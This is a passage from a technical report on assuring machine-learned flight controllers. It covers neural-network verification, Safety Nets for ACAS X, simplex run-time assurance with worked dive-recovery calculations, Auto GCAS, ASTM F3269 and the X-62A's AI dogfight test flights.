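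Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional development processes up to Level C, though this falls short of certification. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warnings and traffic detection as likely candidates. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work lists guidance, research and rulemaking but no approved product.

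### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification could in principle give stronger evidence than a test set, because it covers every input in a region. Engineers state a property and a range for each input. A program then tries to prove that the property holds throughout those ranges, or to find an input that violates it. For the formation-flying network with ten inputs and 100 units, the property might be that the throttle command never rises while the jet is less than 450 feet behind its leader and still closing.

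When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, a command is a simple weighted sum, and a computer can easily find its highest value. The program first works out which units could be either on or off within the chosen ranges, and it may then have to check both cases for each one. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases, and 50 give up to about 10^15. Narrower ranges leave fewer units undecided but create more regions to check. Halving the range of each of the ten inputs produces 1,024 regions.

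Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its type built for neural networks. Its developers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest because its running time grew exponentially with network size.

Many later tools save time by calculating a range for each unit's output without examining every case, but the ranges can be too wide. If two units output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A tool that treats the two ranges separately calculates a range of -1 to 1, so it may fail to prove a property that is true. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance in which no tool was both scalable and able to settle every case.

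Even a successful proof may cover less than an authority needs. The throttle property concerns one command at one moment. To prove that the jet never hits its leader, engineers also need a mathematical model of how both aircraft move, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. Researchers have produced such proofs for simplified versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. Someone also has to write each property, and a handful of properties falls far short of a complete specification of how to fly.

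### A network with a table of its mistakes

Collision avoidance is unusual in having a complete specification. The designers of ACAS X described encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the possible advisories to the pilot, the probability of each next state and a penalty for each bad outcome. A computer worked backwards through this model to score every advisory in every state, and the correct advisory is the one with the highest score.

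The resulting table is too large for current aircraft computers. The raw version takes hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced one needs at least 4 GiB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can approximate the table in far less memory, but it will get some entries wrong.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a study of Safety Nets, a method that corrects those errors. They train a network on the whole table, compare its answers with every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller lookup table. In flight, the program checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. Training and testing on the same data would normally be a serious mistake, but it is acceptable here because the network only ever has to answer for entries in the table.

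Researchers tried 120 combinations of network size, activation function and output format on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, training each combination five times. The best designs had three to five layers of roughly 50 to 100 units.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
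| Entries the networks reproduce | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Compared with 4 GiB, memory use is about 860 times lower for the horizontal system and 18 times lower for the vertical one. On a workstation, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X allows one second between updates.

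This comparison overstates the memory saving, because the 4 GiB table is for a much larger problem. The simplified horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Ordinary tables for the simplified systems, with one byte for the best advisory in each state, would take only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, which is less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but they warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than theirs. Its tables could have over a billion states, compared with 53,792 for each simplified horizontal network. The memory saving at full scale is therefore unproven, but the method guarantees a correct answer for every table entry regardless of how good the network is.

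### Agreement between the grid points

That guarantee covers only a grid of states, but real aircraft also fly between the grid points. The horizontal table has 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. A network that is right at 0 and 9 degrees could in principle give a dangerous answer at 4 degrees, and checking the grid would not reveal it.

Christensen and colleagues avoid this by rounding each real state to the nearest grid point before querying the network. An aircraft at 4 degrees is treated as being at 0, and one at 5 degrees as being at 9. The network therefore receives only inputs that have been checked. But an advisory that is correct for the rounded state may be wrong for the real one, especially near the boundary between turning left and turning right. The original table-based systems handle this more smoothly by blending the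 scores of neighbouring grid points.

An earlier version of Safety Nets, from 2021, addressed the gaps by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes and using formal verification to check whether the network's possible advisories agreed with the table throughout each box. Where the proof failed, the developers stored the table's entry. This method covers the continuous space, but they managed it only with both aircraft at constant speed and a single value for the time to closest approach. The 2026 study checks many more situations but proves less about each one.

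### Air combat has no table of correct answers

Safety Nets would be hard to apply to an AI pilot in air combat because the table would be too large. A table with ten inputs and 40 values for each would have about 10^16 entries and fill more than 10,000 terabytes, and describing a fight between two jets takes more than ten inputs.

Deciding what the table should contain is a bigger problem than storing it. The designers of ACAS X could fill in their table because they could assign probabilities to what the other aircraft would do. In a dogfight, the best turn depends on how the opponent will respond, and the opponent is trying to be hard to predict. In many such games the best strategy is to choose at random among several moves, so no single command is correct for a given state. Engineers could fill a table with the choices of expert pilots, but experts disagree, and a perfect match would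 show only that the network flies like those pilots. A table copied from the trained controller would contain the controller's mistakes.

Learning assurance in general has the same difficulty. Generalisation error measures how far an output is from the right answer, but reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of right answers. The probabilities in Pai's formula are also a problem, because in combat the opponent partly determines which inputs the network receives.

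Some parts of the task do have right answers. A network that measures the distance to a tanker or recognises an aircraft type can go through the W-shaped process much as a civil one would. Engineers can also write limits for a combat controller, such as a ban on descending below 1,000 feet, without knowing the best move.

### Should military authorities adopt the civil standards?

Military authorities have little guidance of their own for learned software, and the US Air Force's 2022 advisory supplied no standards for it. Capdevila Llompart found in 2023 that military efforts lagged behind civil ones. ED-324 would at least give a programme agreed steps for checking its data and for reproducing a network on flight hardware, both of which matter for a combat controller too. Companies such as Airbus and Leonardo, which build both civil and military aircraft, could reuse the evidence across the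 two. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* already draws on EASA's framework, because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

The civil standards leave out what air forces most want to approve. Capdevila Llompart points to evasive manoeuvres, target identification and weapons, which have no civil equivalent, and proposes a separate NATO standardisation agreement. An operational design domain also gives less assurance in war, because an enemy will try to force the aircraft out of it.

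The FAA has a different complaint, that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This fits the shift towards measurable results that Dayton Aerospace expected in the new American airworthiness handbook, so a US military programme may find the FAA's approach easier to adopt than the European process.

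EASA does not allow a network's assurance level to be reduced simply because the network is one part of a larger system. A military programme that plans to assign its AI pilot a lower level, with other software able to overrule it, would have to justify that level from its own safety analysis.

The civil standards look worth adopting for learned sensors and for moving a trained network onto the flight computer. For a combat controller, they are more useful as a source of checks than as a route to approval. A military programme could still apply the relevant parts of ED-324 to a Level A controller and ask the responsible official to accept the risk from the missing evidence.

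## Monitors that switch to a backup controller

A military programme can justify a lower assurance level for its AI pilot only if other software can reliably override it. In the simplex architecture, a monitor watches an unverified controller and switches control to a simpler, verified one before the aircraft reaches a state it cannot recover from. Engineers devised simplex in the 1990s to try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake would be dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the run-time layer of its proposal for vehicles and drones that rely on large AI models.

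### The parts of a simplex system

The primary controller flies the mission. It can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot. The backup controller continuously works out a safe command, such as levelling the wings and climbing. The monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the states from which the backup could still save it, and the decision logic connects one controller or the other to the control surfaces. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which engineers certify everything except the primary controller in advance.

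They can do this because they can write complete requirements for the other parts. A backup that only has to get the jet away from the ground, for example, needs no tactics. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory tutorial, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that the safety proof does not depend on the primary controller, so engineers need not repeat it when developers retrain the network. They also warn that programmes still need some confidence in the primary controller. A network that keeps pushing against its limits may never crash the jet, but the backup will do much of the flying and the mission will fail.

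The monitor and backup also have to be isolated from the neural network in the computer. Neural networks usually run on large general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, with many outside software libraries and unpredictable delays. If the monitor shared that environment, a crash or cyberattack could disable both it and the network. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the network in one isolated section of a chip and the sensors, monitor and backup in another. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor treats the delay like any other fault and switches to the backup. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, which are much simpler to control than a jet.

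### Constraint set and safe set

The constraint set contains every state in which the vehicle is not currently breaking a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The safe set leaves out such states because it contains only the states in the constraint set from which the vehicle can also avoid breaking a limit later.

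Engineers define this more exactly with a property called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if the aircraft, once inside the set, never leaves it while that controller is flying. If C is the constraint set and S is a safe set inside it, then

x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the state of the aircraft at time t. Because S lies entirely within C, an aircraft that stays in S never breaks a limit.

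A safe set is therefore specific to a particular backup controller. An aircraft that can brake, turn or climb harder has a larger safe set. The largest possible safe set is called the viability kernel, and no controller could prevent a violation outside it. Engineers want the safe set to be close to that size, because the primary controller can operate only inside it.

### Pulling out of a dive

Suppose a jet is flying at 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive and must stay above a minimum height that engineers have set, called the floor. Its backup controller levels the flight path with a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. The pull-up starts one second after the monitor's decision.

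The jet descends at 250 × sin 30°, or 125 m/s, so the delay costs 125 m. During the pull-up, the jet follows a curve that is roughly part of a circle. One g of lift goes into holding up the aircraft's weight, and the rest bends the flight path. With V for speed, n for the number of g and g for gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s², the radius of the circle is

R = V²/(g(n − 1)) = 250²/(9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,593 m.

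Pulling out of a 30-degree dive to level flight along this circle loses R(1 − cos 30°), or about 213 m of height. Adding the height lost during the delay gives 338 m. The table repeats the calculation for a gentler backup that pulls 3 g.

| | 5 g pull-up | 3 g pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost during the delay | 125 m | 125 m |
| Radius of the pull-up | 1,593 m | 3,186 m |
| Height lost in the pull-up | 213 m | 427 m |
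| Total | 338 m | 552 m |

The monitor must therefore switch at least 340 m above the floor with the 5 g backup, and at least 550 m above it with the 3 g backup. A jet in this dive 400 m above the floor is inside the safe set of the 5 g backup but outside that of the 3 g backup.

For any dive angle γ and delay τ, the condition for being in the safe set is

height above floor ≥ Vτ sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ)/(g(n − 1)).

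At 60 degrees, the 5 g backup needs about 1,010 m, three times as much as at 30 degrees. The formula slightly overestimates the height needed, because it subtracts a full g from the lift throughout the pull-up, which is correct only at the bottom. Integrating the motion at constant speed gives 335 m and 538 m instead. Leaving out part of the delay would be a worse mistake, because a jet that is upside down and needs two more seconds to roll upright loses another 250 m before the pull-up begins.

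### One control cycle

Suppose the flight computer runs 50 control cycles a second, so the diving jet loses 2.5 m of height in each. At the start of one cycle, the sensors measure the jet at 342 m above the floor. The learned controller commands the jet to hold the dive, while the backup controller calculates its own command, a 5 g pull-up. The monitor predicts that the learned controller's command would leave the jet at 339.5 m one cycle later. That is more than the 338 m the backup needs, so the decision logic passes the learned controller's command to the control surfaces.

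In the next cycle, the learned controller again commands the jet to hold the dive. The monitor now predicts a height of 337 m, which is too low for the backup to keep the jet above the floor. The decision logic rejects the command and switches to the backup. The jet is still at 339.5 m, so the backup levels it out about a metre above the floor.

The monitor has to test the predicted state because it would be too late to act once the jet had left the safe set. The one-metre margin is correct only if every number in the calculation is right. Engineers therefore add a buffer by making the monitor switch earlier than the formula requires. The size of the buffer depends on errors in the sensors and the aircraft model.

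### Finding the safe set before or during flight

For the dive, engineers can work out the safe set on the ground and load it into the flight computer as a single formula. Hobbs and colleagues call this an explicit safe set. In flight, the monitor only has to compare two numbers, which takes little computing power and is easy to verify.

A realistic aircraft model has many more variables than height and dive angle. One common F-16 simulation uses 16, including rotation rates and engine lag. A table with 20 values for each variable would have about 6.6 × 10²⁰ entries. Engineers can sometimes find a formula that covers part of the true safe set, but it may be so cautious that the monitor overrules the primary controller when there is no danger.

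The alternative is to calculate in flight whether a given state is safe. The monitor simulates the backup controller from the predicted next state and checks that the simulated path breaks no limit. The path must also end somewhere the aircraft can stay indefinitely. A jet cannot stop in the air, so engineers may choose a holding circle at a safe altitude as the end point. Without this condition, the monitor could approve a ten-second path that ends in level flight toward a nearby mountainside. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of states that pass this check an implicit safe set, because nobody writes down its boundary.

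Simulating in flight suits a jet close to the ground, where preparing a formula for every valley would be impractical. If the terrain data change or the jet drops a heavy weapon, engineers can update the simulation without recalculating the whole safe set. But simulating adds to the flight computer's workload, and the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The computer also checks only separate points on the path. At 250 m/s with ten points a second, the points are 25 m apart, so the computer could miss a radio mast between two of them. Engineers reduce this risk by using finer steps or a wider buffer.

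Designers can also combine the two methods by computing a small safe set before flight and using the simulation to check whether the backup controller can reach it. The larger the set, the shorter the simulation has to be.

### Giving control back

After the backup takes over, the decision logic needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. In an unlatched design, it returns control as soon as the monitor no longer detects danger. With the diving jet, the backup raises the nose a little, the jet re-enters the safe set, the learned controller resumes the dive, and a few cycles later the monitor has to switch again. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out the machinery that moves the control surfaces. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a vehicle unstable, even if each would keep it stable by itself.

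A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. The condition might be that a fixed time has passed, the aircraft has reached a particular state or a human operator has investigated. For the diving jet, engineers could set the monitor to switch to the backup at 340 m and return control only when the jet is climbing through 600 m. Separating the two thresholds is called hysteresis. Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands during the handover so that the control surfaces do not jump.

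Whether the monitor should return control to the primary controller depends on why that controller went wrong. If it made one bad decision in an unusual situation, returning control early adds little risk and saves the mission. If its software has failed or an attacker has taken it over, it will probably repeat the mistake, so it is safer to latch the backup in control until a human releases it. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's state cannot distinguish these cases. One compromise would be to return control automatically after the first intervention and latch permanently after the third within a few minutes.

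### Checking an unproven backup in flight

Traditional simplex depends on a proof before flight that the backup controller works from every state in its safe set. Engineers can produce this proof systematically for simple linear systems, but they have no general method for an aircraft, whose response to the controls changes with speed and angle of attack. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces the advance proof with a check in every control cycle, and its backup controller can itself be an unverified neural network.

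Each cycle begins when the primary controller proposes a command. The backup completes the plan by adding a series of commands meant to bring the aircraft to safety. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan breaks no limit and ends in a condition that the aircraft can hold forever, the monitor stores it in place of the previous plan. Otherwise it keeps the old one. The aircraft then carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next cycle.

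In the safety proof, the aircraft starts with a safe plan in memory, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. Once the aircraft carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. So the aircraft always has a safe plan to follow, whatever either controller proposes, even if the monitor runs out of time to check a new plan. Every new plan starts with the primary controller's command, so the primary controller regains control as soon as the monitor accepts one.

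Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s spaced evenly around a circle and flying towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The primary controller flew each jet to the opposite side. The backup used neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, so they were likely to make mistakes in larger groups. The first stored plan was for all the jets to fly in clockwise circles, and the monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet.

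| Number of jets | Diameter of the circle | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone were unsafe with three jets and with 15. With four, they kept the jets apart but sent them on long detours, while Black-Box Simplex kept them much closer to the direct route. The 15 jets crossed in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

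These results support the logic of the method more than its readiness for combat aircraft. The monitor checked each plan with the same model that then simulated the flight, so a margin of half a foot was enough. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by calculating every position each robot might reach. This took about two milliseconds, but the robots' motion followed simple linear equations. The motion of the 15 jets follows nonlinear equations with 240 variables in total, which makes such calculations far harder.

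Simulation speed also limits the monitor. On a laptop, the F-16 model ran 55 times faster than real time for one jet. At that speed, a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 jets in each two-second control cycle, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code and parallel processors would help, and a late check only keeps the jets on their old plan. The monitor also had every jet's plan in advance, which uncrewed aircraft flying together could share but an enemy pilot would not.

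### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a simplex system with a human as the primary controller. The US Air Force has used it on operational fighters since late 2014 to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents cause 26 per cent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

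Auto GCAS computes its safe set in flight. It uses navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance to continuously predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a buffer. When the path is about to touch the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. The recovery is latched only until the aircraft is clear of the ground, when the system returns control to the pilot.

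On 5 May 2016 (the date given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*), a foreign student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. In the account by Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 then fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, more than twice the rate of descent in the dive example. The instructor, watching from another jet, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

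The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS does not activate during aerial refuelling, when a subsystem it needs has failed, or when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack too high for a safe recovery. To avoid interfering, it does not activate during landing, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of aims was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

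The designers therefore had to define what counted as an unnecessary recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 190 m in 1.5 seconds, so a 5 g recovery could begin anywhere between about 340 m and 530 m above the ground.

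Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one recovery in about 550 would fail. An affordable test programme could produce this useful result because engineers had to test only one manoeuvre, whereas a test of a complete AI pilot would have to cover everything it might do.

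In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The true number may be higher, because Lockheed Martin gives the same count on a web page that refers to June 2019 as a future date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the U.S. Navy will begin fitting it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

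### From a human pilot to an AI pilot

Auto GCAS is good evidence that an air force can approve software that takes control away from the pilot, and that such software can work for years on hundreds of aircraft. It is weaker evidence that the same system would keep a learned controller from hitting the ground. Human pilots are afraid of the ground and seldom come near the limit at which Auto GCAS takes over. A network whose training rewarded low flying may fly at that limit on every sortie, so any gap in the monitor's coverage would matter much more often.

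Some of the design rules would also have to change for an AI pilot. Auto GCAS does not activate when the aircraft is slow and at a high angle of attack, which is reasonable when a trained pilot can take responsibility. An AI pilot could fly into the same condition and leave the jet unprotected, so engineers would need an additional limit to keep the network away from states in which the recovery is unavailable. The X-62A's safety trips similarly disconnect AI agents when the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers would also have to let only humans switch the system off or interrupt a recovery. They could use larger buffers if the mission allowed it, because false alarms would not reduce a network's trust in the monitor as they can a human pilot's.

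A fixed recovery can fail in a narrow valley, where a jet may be able to turn away from a slope that it cannot climb over. Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network at Turkish Aerospace to find such escape routes for a simulated jet trainer, penalizing it for each collision. The network receives a 16-by-16 grid of distances to the terrain ahead and moves the ailerons and elevator. The researchers report that company experts approved of the results, but give no failure rate. If this network were the backup in traditional simplex, the jet's safety would depend on an unverified controller, which simplex is meant to prevent. Black-Box Simplex could use the network if the monitor had time to check each escape route before the jet followed it.

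### The standard ASTM F3269

ASTM International published F3269, its first standard for run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft, in 2017 and the second edition, F3269-21, in 2021. ASTM reviews its standards every five years, so the second edition came due for revision or reapproval in 2026.

F3269 sets out an architecture in which verified components keep an unverified function within safe limits. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the monitor, the backup controller and the decision logic require extensive verification. In return, an applicant can use a primary controller that could not meet existing certification standards. The first edition was based on simplex, and the second also allows for filters that correct a command instead of replacing it.

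The US Air Force's 2022 advisory seemed to be referring to this kind of arrangement when it said that programmes might need "specific architectures" for learned software. The standard is voluntary, but a military programme could propose it as part of its certification basis. The programme would still have to calculate and justify its own switching limits, such as the 340 m in the dive example. Black-Box Simplex would be harder to fit in, because its backup is unverified and safety depends almost entirely on the monitor.

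F3269 also allows several backup controllers, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to keep the jet out of prohibited airspace. Two of them may need control at once. One experimental design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. This keeps each backup simple enough to verify separately, but the jet may enter prohibited airspace while it avoids a hill. Engineers can instead build one backup that accounts for all the limits together. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin did this for ground and mid-air collisions by combining Auto GCAS with a similar system for avoiding other aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, integration produces better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time.

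Backups can also depend on one another. Phan and colleagues studied a rover with a backup planner that sends it to a charging station when the battery runs low. Only the backup navigation software guarantees that the rover can get there on the remaining charge, so both backups have to take over together. An uncrewed jet that returns to base when low on fuel would need the same coordination if a learned controller normally chose its route.

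## How the X-62A was cleared to fly with AI agents

The X-62A also has a simplex arrangement, but its last backup is a human pilot. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the aircraft, a two-seat F-16, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. For more than two decades the school used it, as the NF-16D, to test experimental flight controls and imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force renamed it in 2021 and upgraded its computers so it could run machine-learned software.

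Much of that software came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme begun in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. ACE used dogfighting (close-range air combat) as a test problem for AI that pilots could trust. Its developers call their learned controllers "agents".

### The layers between an agent and the aircraft

An ACE agent controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, and did not move the control surfaces directly. The F-16's designers made the airframe less stable to make it manoeuvre better, so a flight control computer has to correct it constantly. A pilot's stick movement is a request to that computer. When an agent makes the same kind of request, conventional software still keeps the jet stable.

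The agent's commands go to a Lockheed Martin module called the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS). According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which covers later flights of a safety filter on the same aircraft, SACS sends the aircraft's state to the experimental software and converts the software's commands into lower-level commands for the actuators that move the control surfaces.

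SACS works with the VISTA Simulation System, the software that lets the X-62A handle like a different aircraft. VISTA, the X-62A's other name, stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. According to Calspan, which helps the school operate the jet, the simulation system runs alongside the F-16's original flight control computer.

The simulation system also confines experiments to a small part of the F-16's flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres that the aircraft can handle. When an agent first leaves that part, the jet is still within the full envelope. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a hazard analysis of a planned formation flight, explains that this margin gives the safety pilot room to recover.

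The safety trips enforce the smaller envelope automatically. The safety pilot can also disengage the agent at any time.

### One safety trip

The trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. Suppose one is set at 7 g on an airframe built for 9 g, and an agent chasing an opponent pulls hard enough to raise the load by 5 g per second. If the trip takes a tenth of a second to disengage the agent, the load peaks at about 7.5 g. If a safety pilot had to disengage it instead and took half a second to react, the load would reach 9.5 g, more than the airframe is built for.

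Once the trip disconnects the agent, the aircraft goes back to handling like an ordinary F-16. The system stabilises it and gives control to the safety pilot. The jet doesn't level out at once, because it is still rolling, turning or diving when the trip occurs. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current that things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

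In simplex terms, the agent is the primary controller and the trips are the monitor. The F-16's own control system is the backup for the first moments, followed by the safety pilot. Because control passes to a person, the agent cannot take it back as soon as the danger is over, which prevents the rapid switching that occurs in unlatched designs. The automatic part of the backup only has to leave the jet in a state from which a trained pilot can carry on, whereas Auto GCAS must fly a whole recovery.

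### Why engineers left the trips alone

The Air Force first proved the safety trips in the late 1990s and kept them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for AI. It had always used the jet to fly unproven control software, and a badly designed conventional controller can overload a jet as quickly as a neural network can. Engineers did not need to redesign the trips for machine learning because a trip set at 7 g responds to the load, whatever caused it.

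Changing the safety trips would also have weakened the evidence that they work. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*, credits the aircraft with 30 years of demonstrated safety protections. That record applies only to the system that was tested, just as test hours apply only to a particular version of a network. If the school had tailored new trips to AI, it would have relied on an unproven monitor to supervise what Gray called "completely unproven robots".

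Gray says all of these flight tests were rated "low risk", which in flight testing means no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The layers make that rating possible because an agent can cause a crash only if it flies the aircraft towards a limit, the trip fails, and the pilot fails to recover. Engineers can assume that the agent will always fly towards a limit, which sets the probability of the first failure to 1. If the trip failed once in 1,000 times, for example, and the pilot then failed to recover once in 100, one in 100,000 of the agent's mistakes would cause a crash.

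Those figures are only illustrative, and multiplying them is correct only if the failures are independent. A faulty airspeed sensor, for example, could mislead both the trips and the pilot. But the school could rate a test as low risk without evidence about how well the agent flies, because the calculation doesn't use any.

This reasoning is less convincing for mid-air collisions, because a jet can be well within its speed and load limits while on course to hit another jet. In 2015 the school used the same aircraft to test a conventional controller that joined a lead aircraft in formation. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues report that an automatic collision-avoidance system was on board but only recorded when it would have acted, and that the safety pilot was the main protection. For the ACE dogfights, the team also trained the agents to avoid collisions and worked up to close passes in stages.

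### From simulated opponents to a live F-16

ACE agents learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements, and in August 2020 one of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. That win was weak evidence that an agent was fit to fly. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the simulations did not at first include rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The developers added these rules before live flying began. Each team then tested its agent in a software simulation and again with flight hardware connected to the simulation.

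Agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022, making 12 flights. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the ACE agents. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, shared the flights with ACE and used its own agents to practise combat at longer range. All the opponents were computer-generated, so the agents had no second aircraft to collide with, but they had to stay inside the real boundaries of the test airspace. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

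In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with the two jets flying nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, as seems likely for jets flying towards each other, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot very little time to correct a bad turn.

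Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the pilots did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron said that pilots never had to take control from an agent in the earlier flights either. He would not say who won the dogfights, citing classification.

### Which flights the 21 include

The most often quoted number of ACE flights is 21, but sources differ on which flights it includes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 21 missions before the dogfights. In the Air Force's statement, Kohler gives 21 test flights "in total" right after describing the progress from the first installation of agents to the first dogfight. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* cites a Defense Department update that dates the 21 flights to between December 2022 and September 2023,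 the month of the dogfights.

The 21 flights therefore almost certainly include the dogfights, and two official accounts support this. The magazine may have mistaken the total for the whole campaign for the number of flights before the dogfights. The total does not include later flights, because DARPA says the autonomous combat demonstrations continued in 2024. If all 12 flights of December 2022 count towards the 21, the other nine, including the dogfights, took place in 2023.

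Over the same 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of what the Air Force calls flight-critical software, an average of over 4,700 per flight. "Flight-critical" is an odd label in airworthiness terms, because the trips and the pilot were there to keep a fault in an agent from crashing the jet. Gray makes clear that the team did not change the trips.

### Checking that agents follow the training rules

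Human fighter pilots practise combat under training rules, which set limits such as a minimum altitude and specify when to stop. A pilot who sees a dangerous situation calls "knock it off", and everyone stops fighting. The ACE team used similar limits for its agents. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet as one criterion for stopping an engagement. Even if that altitude is measured from sea level, it is about 7,700 feet (2,300 m) above the ground at Edwards, which is more than twice the height needed for the 5 g pull-up from a 60-degree dive in the earlier example.

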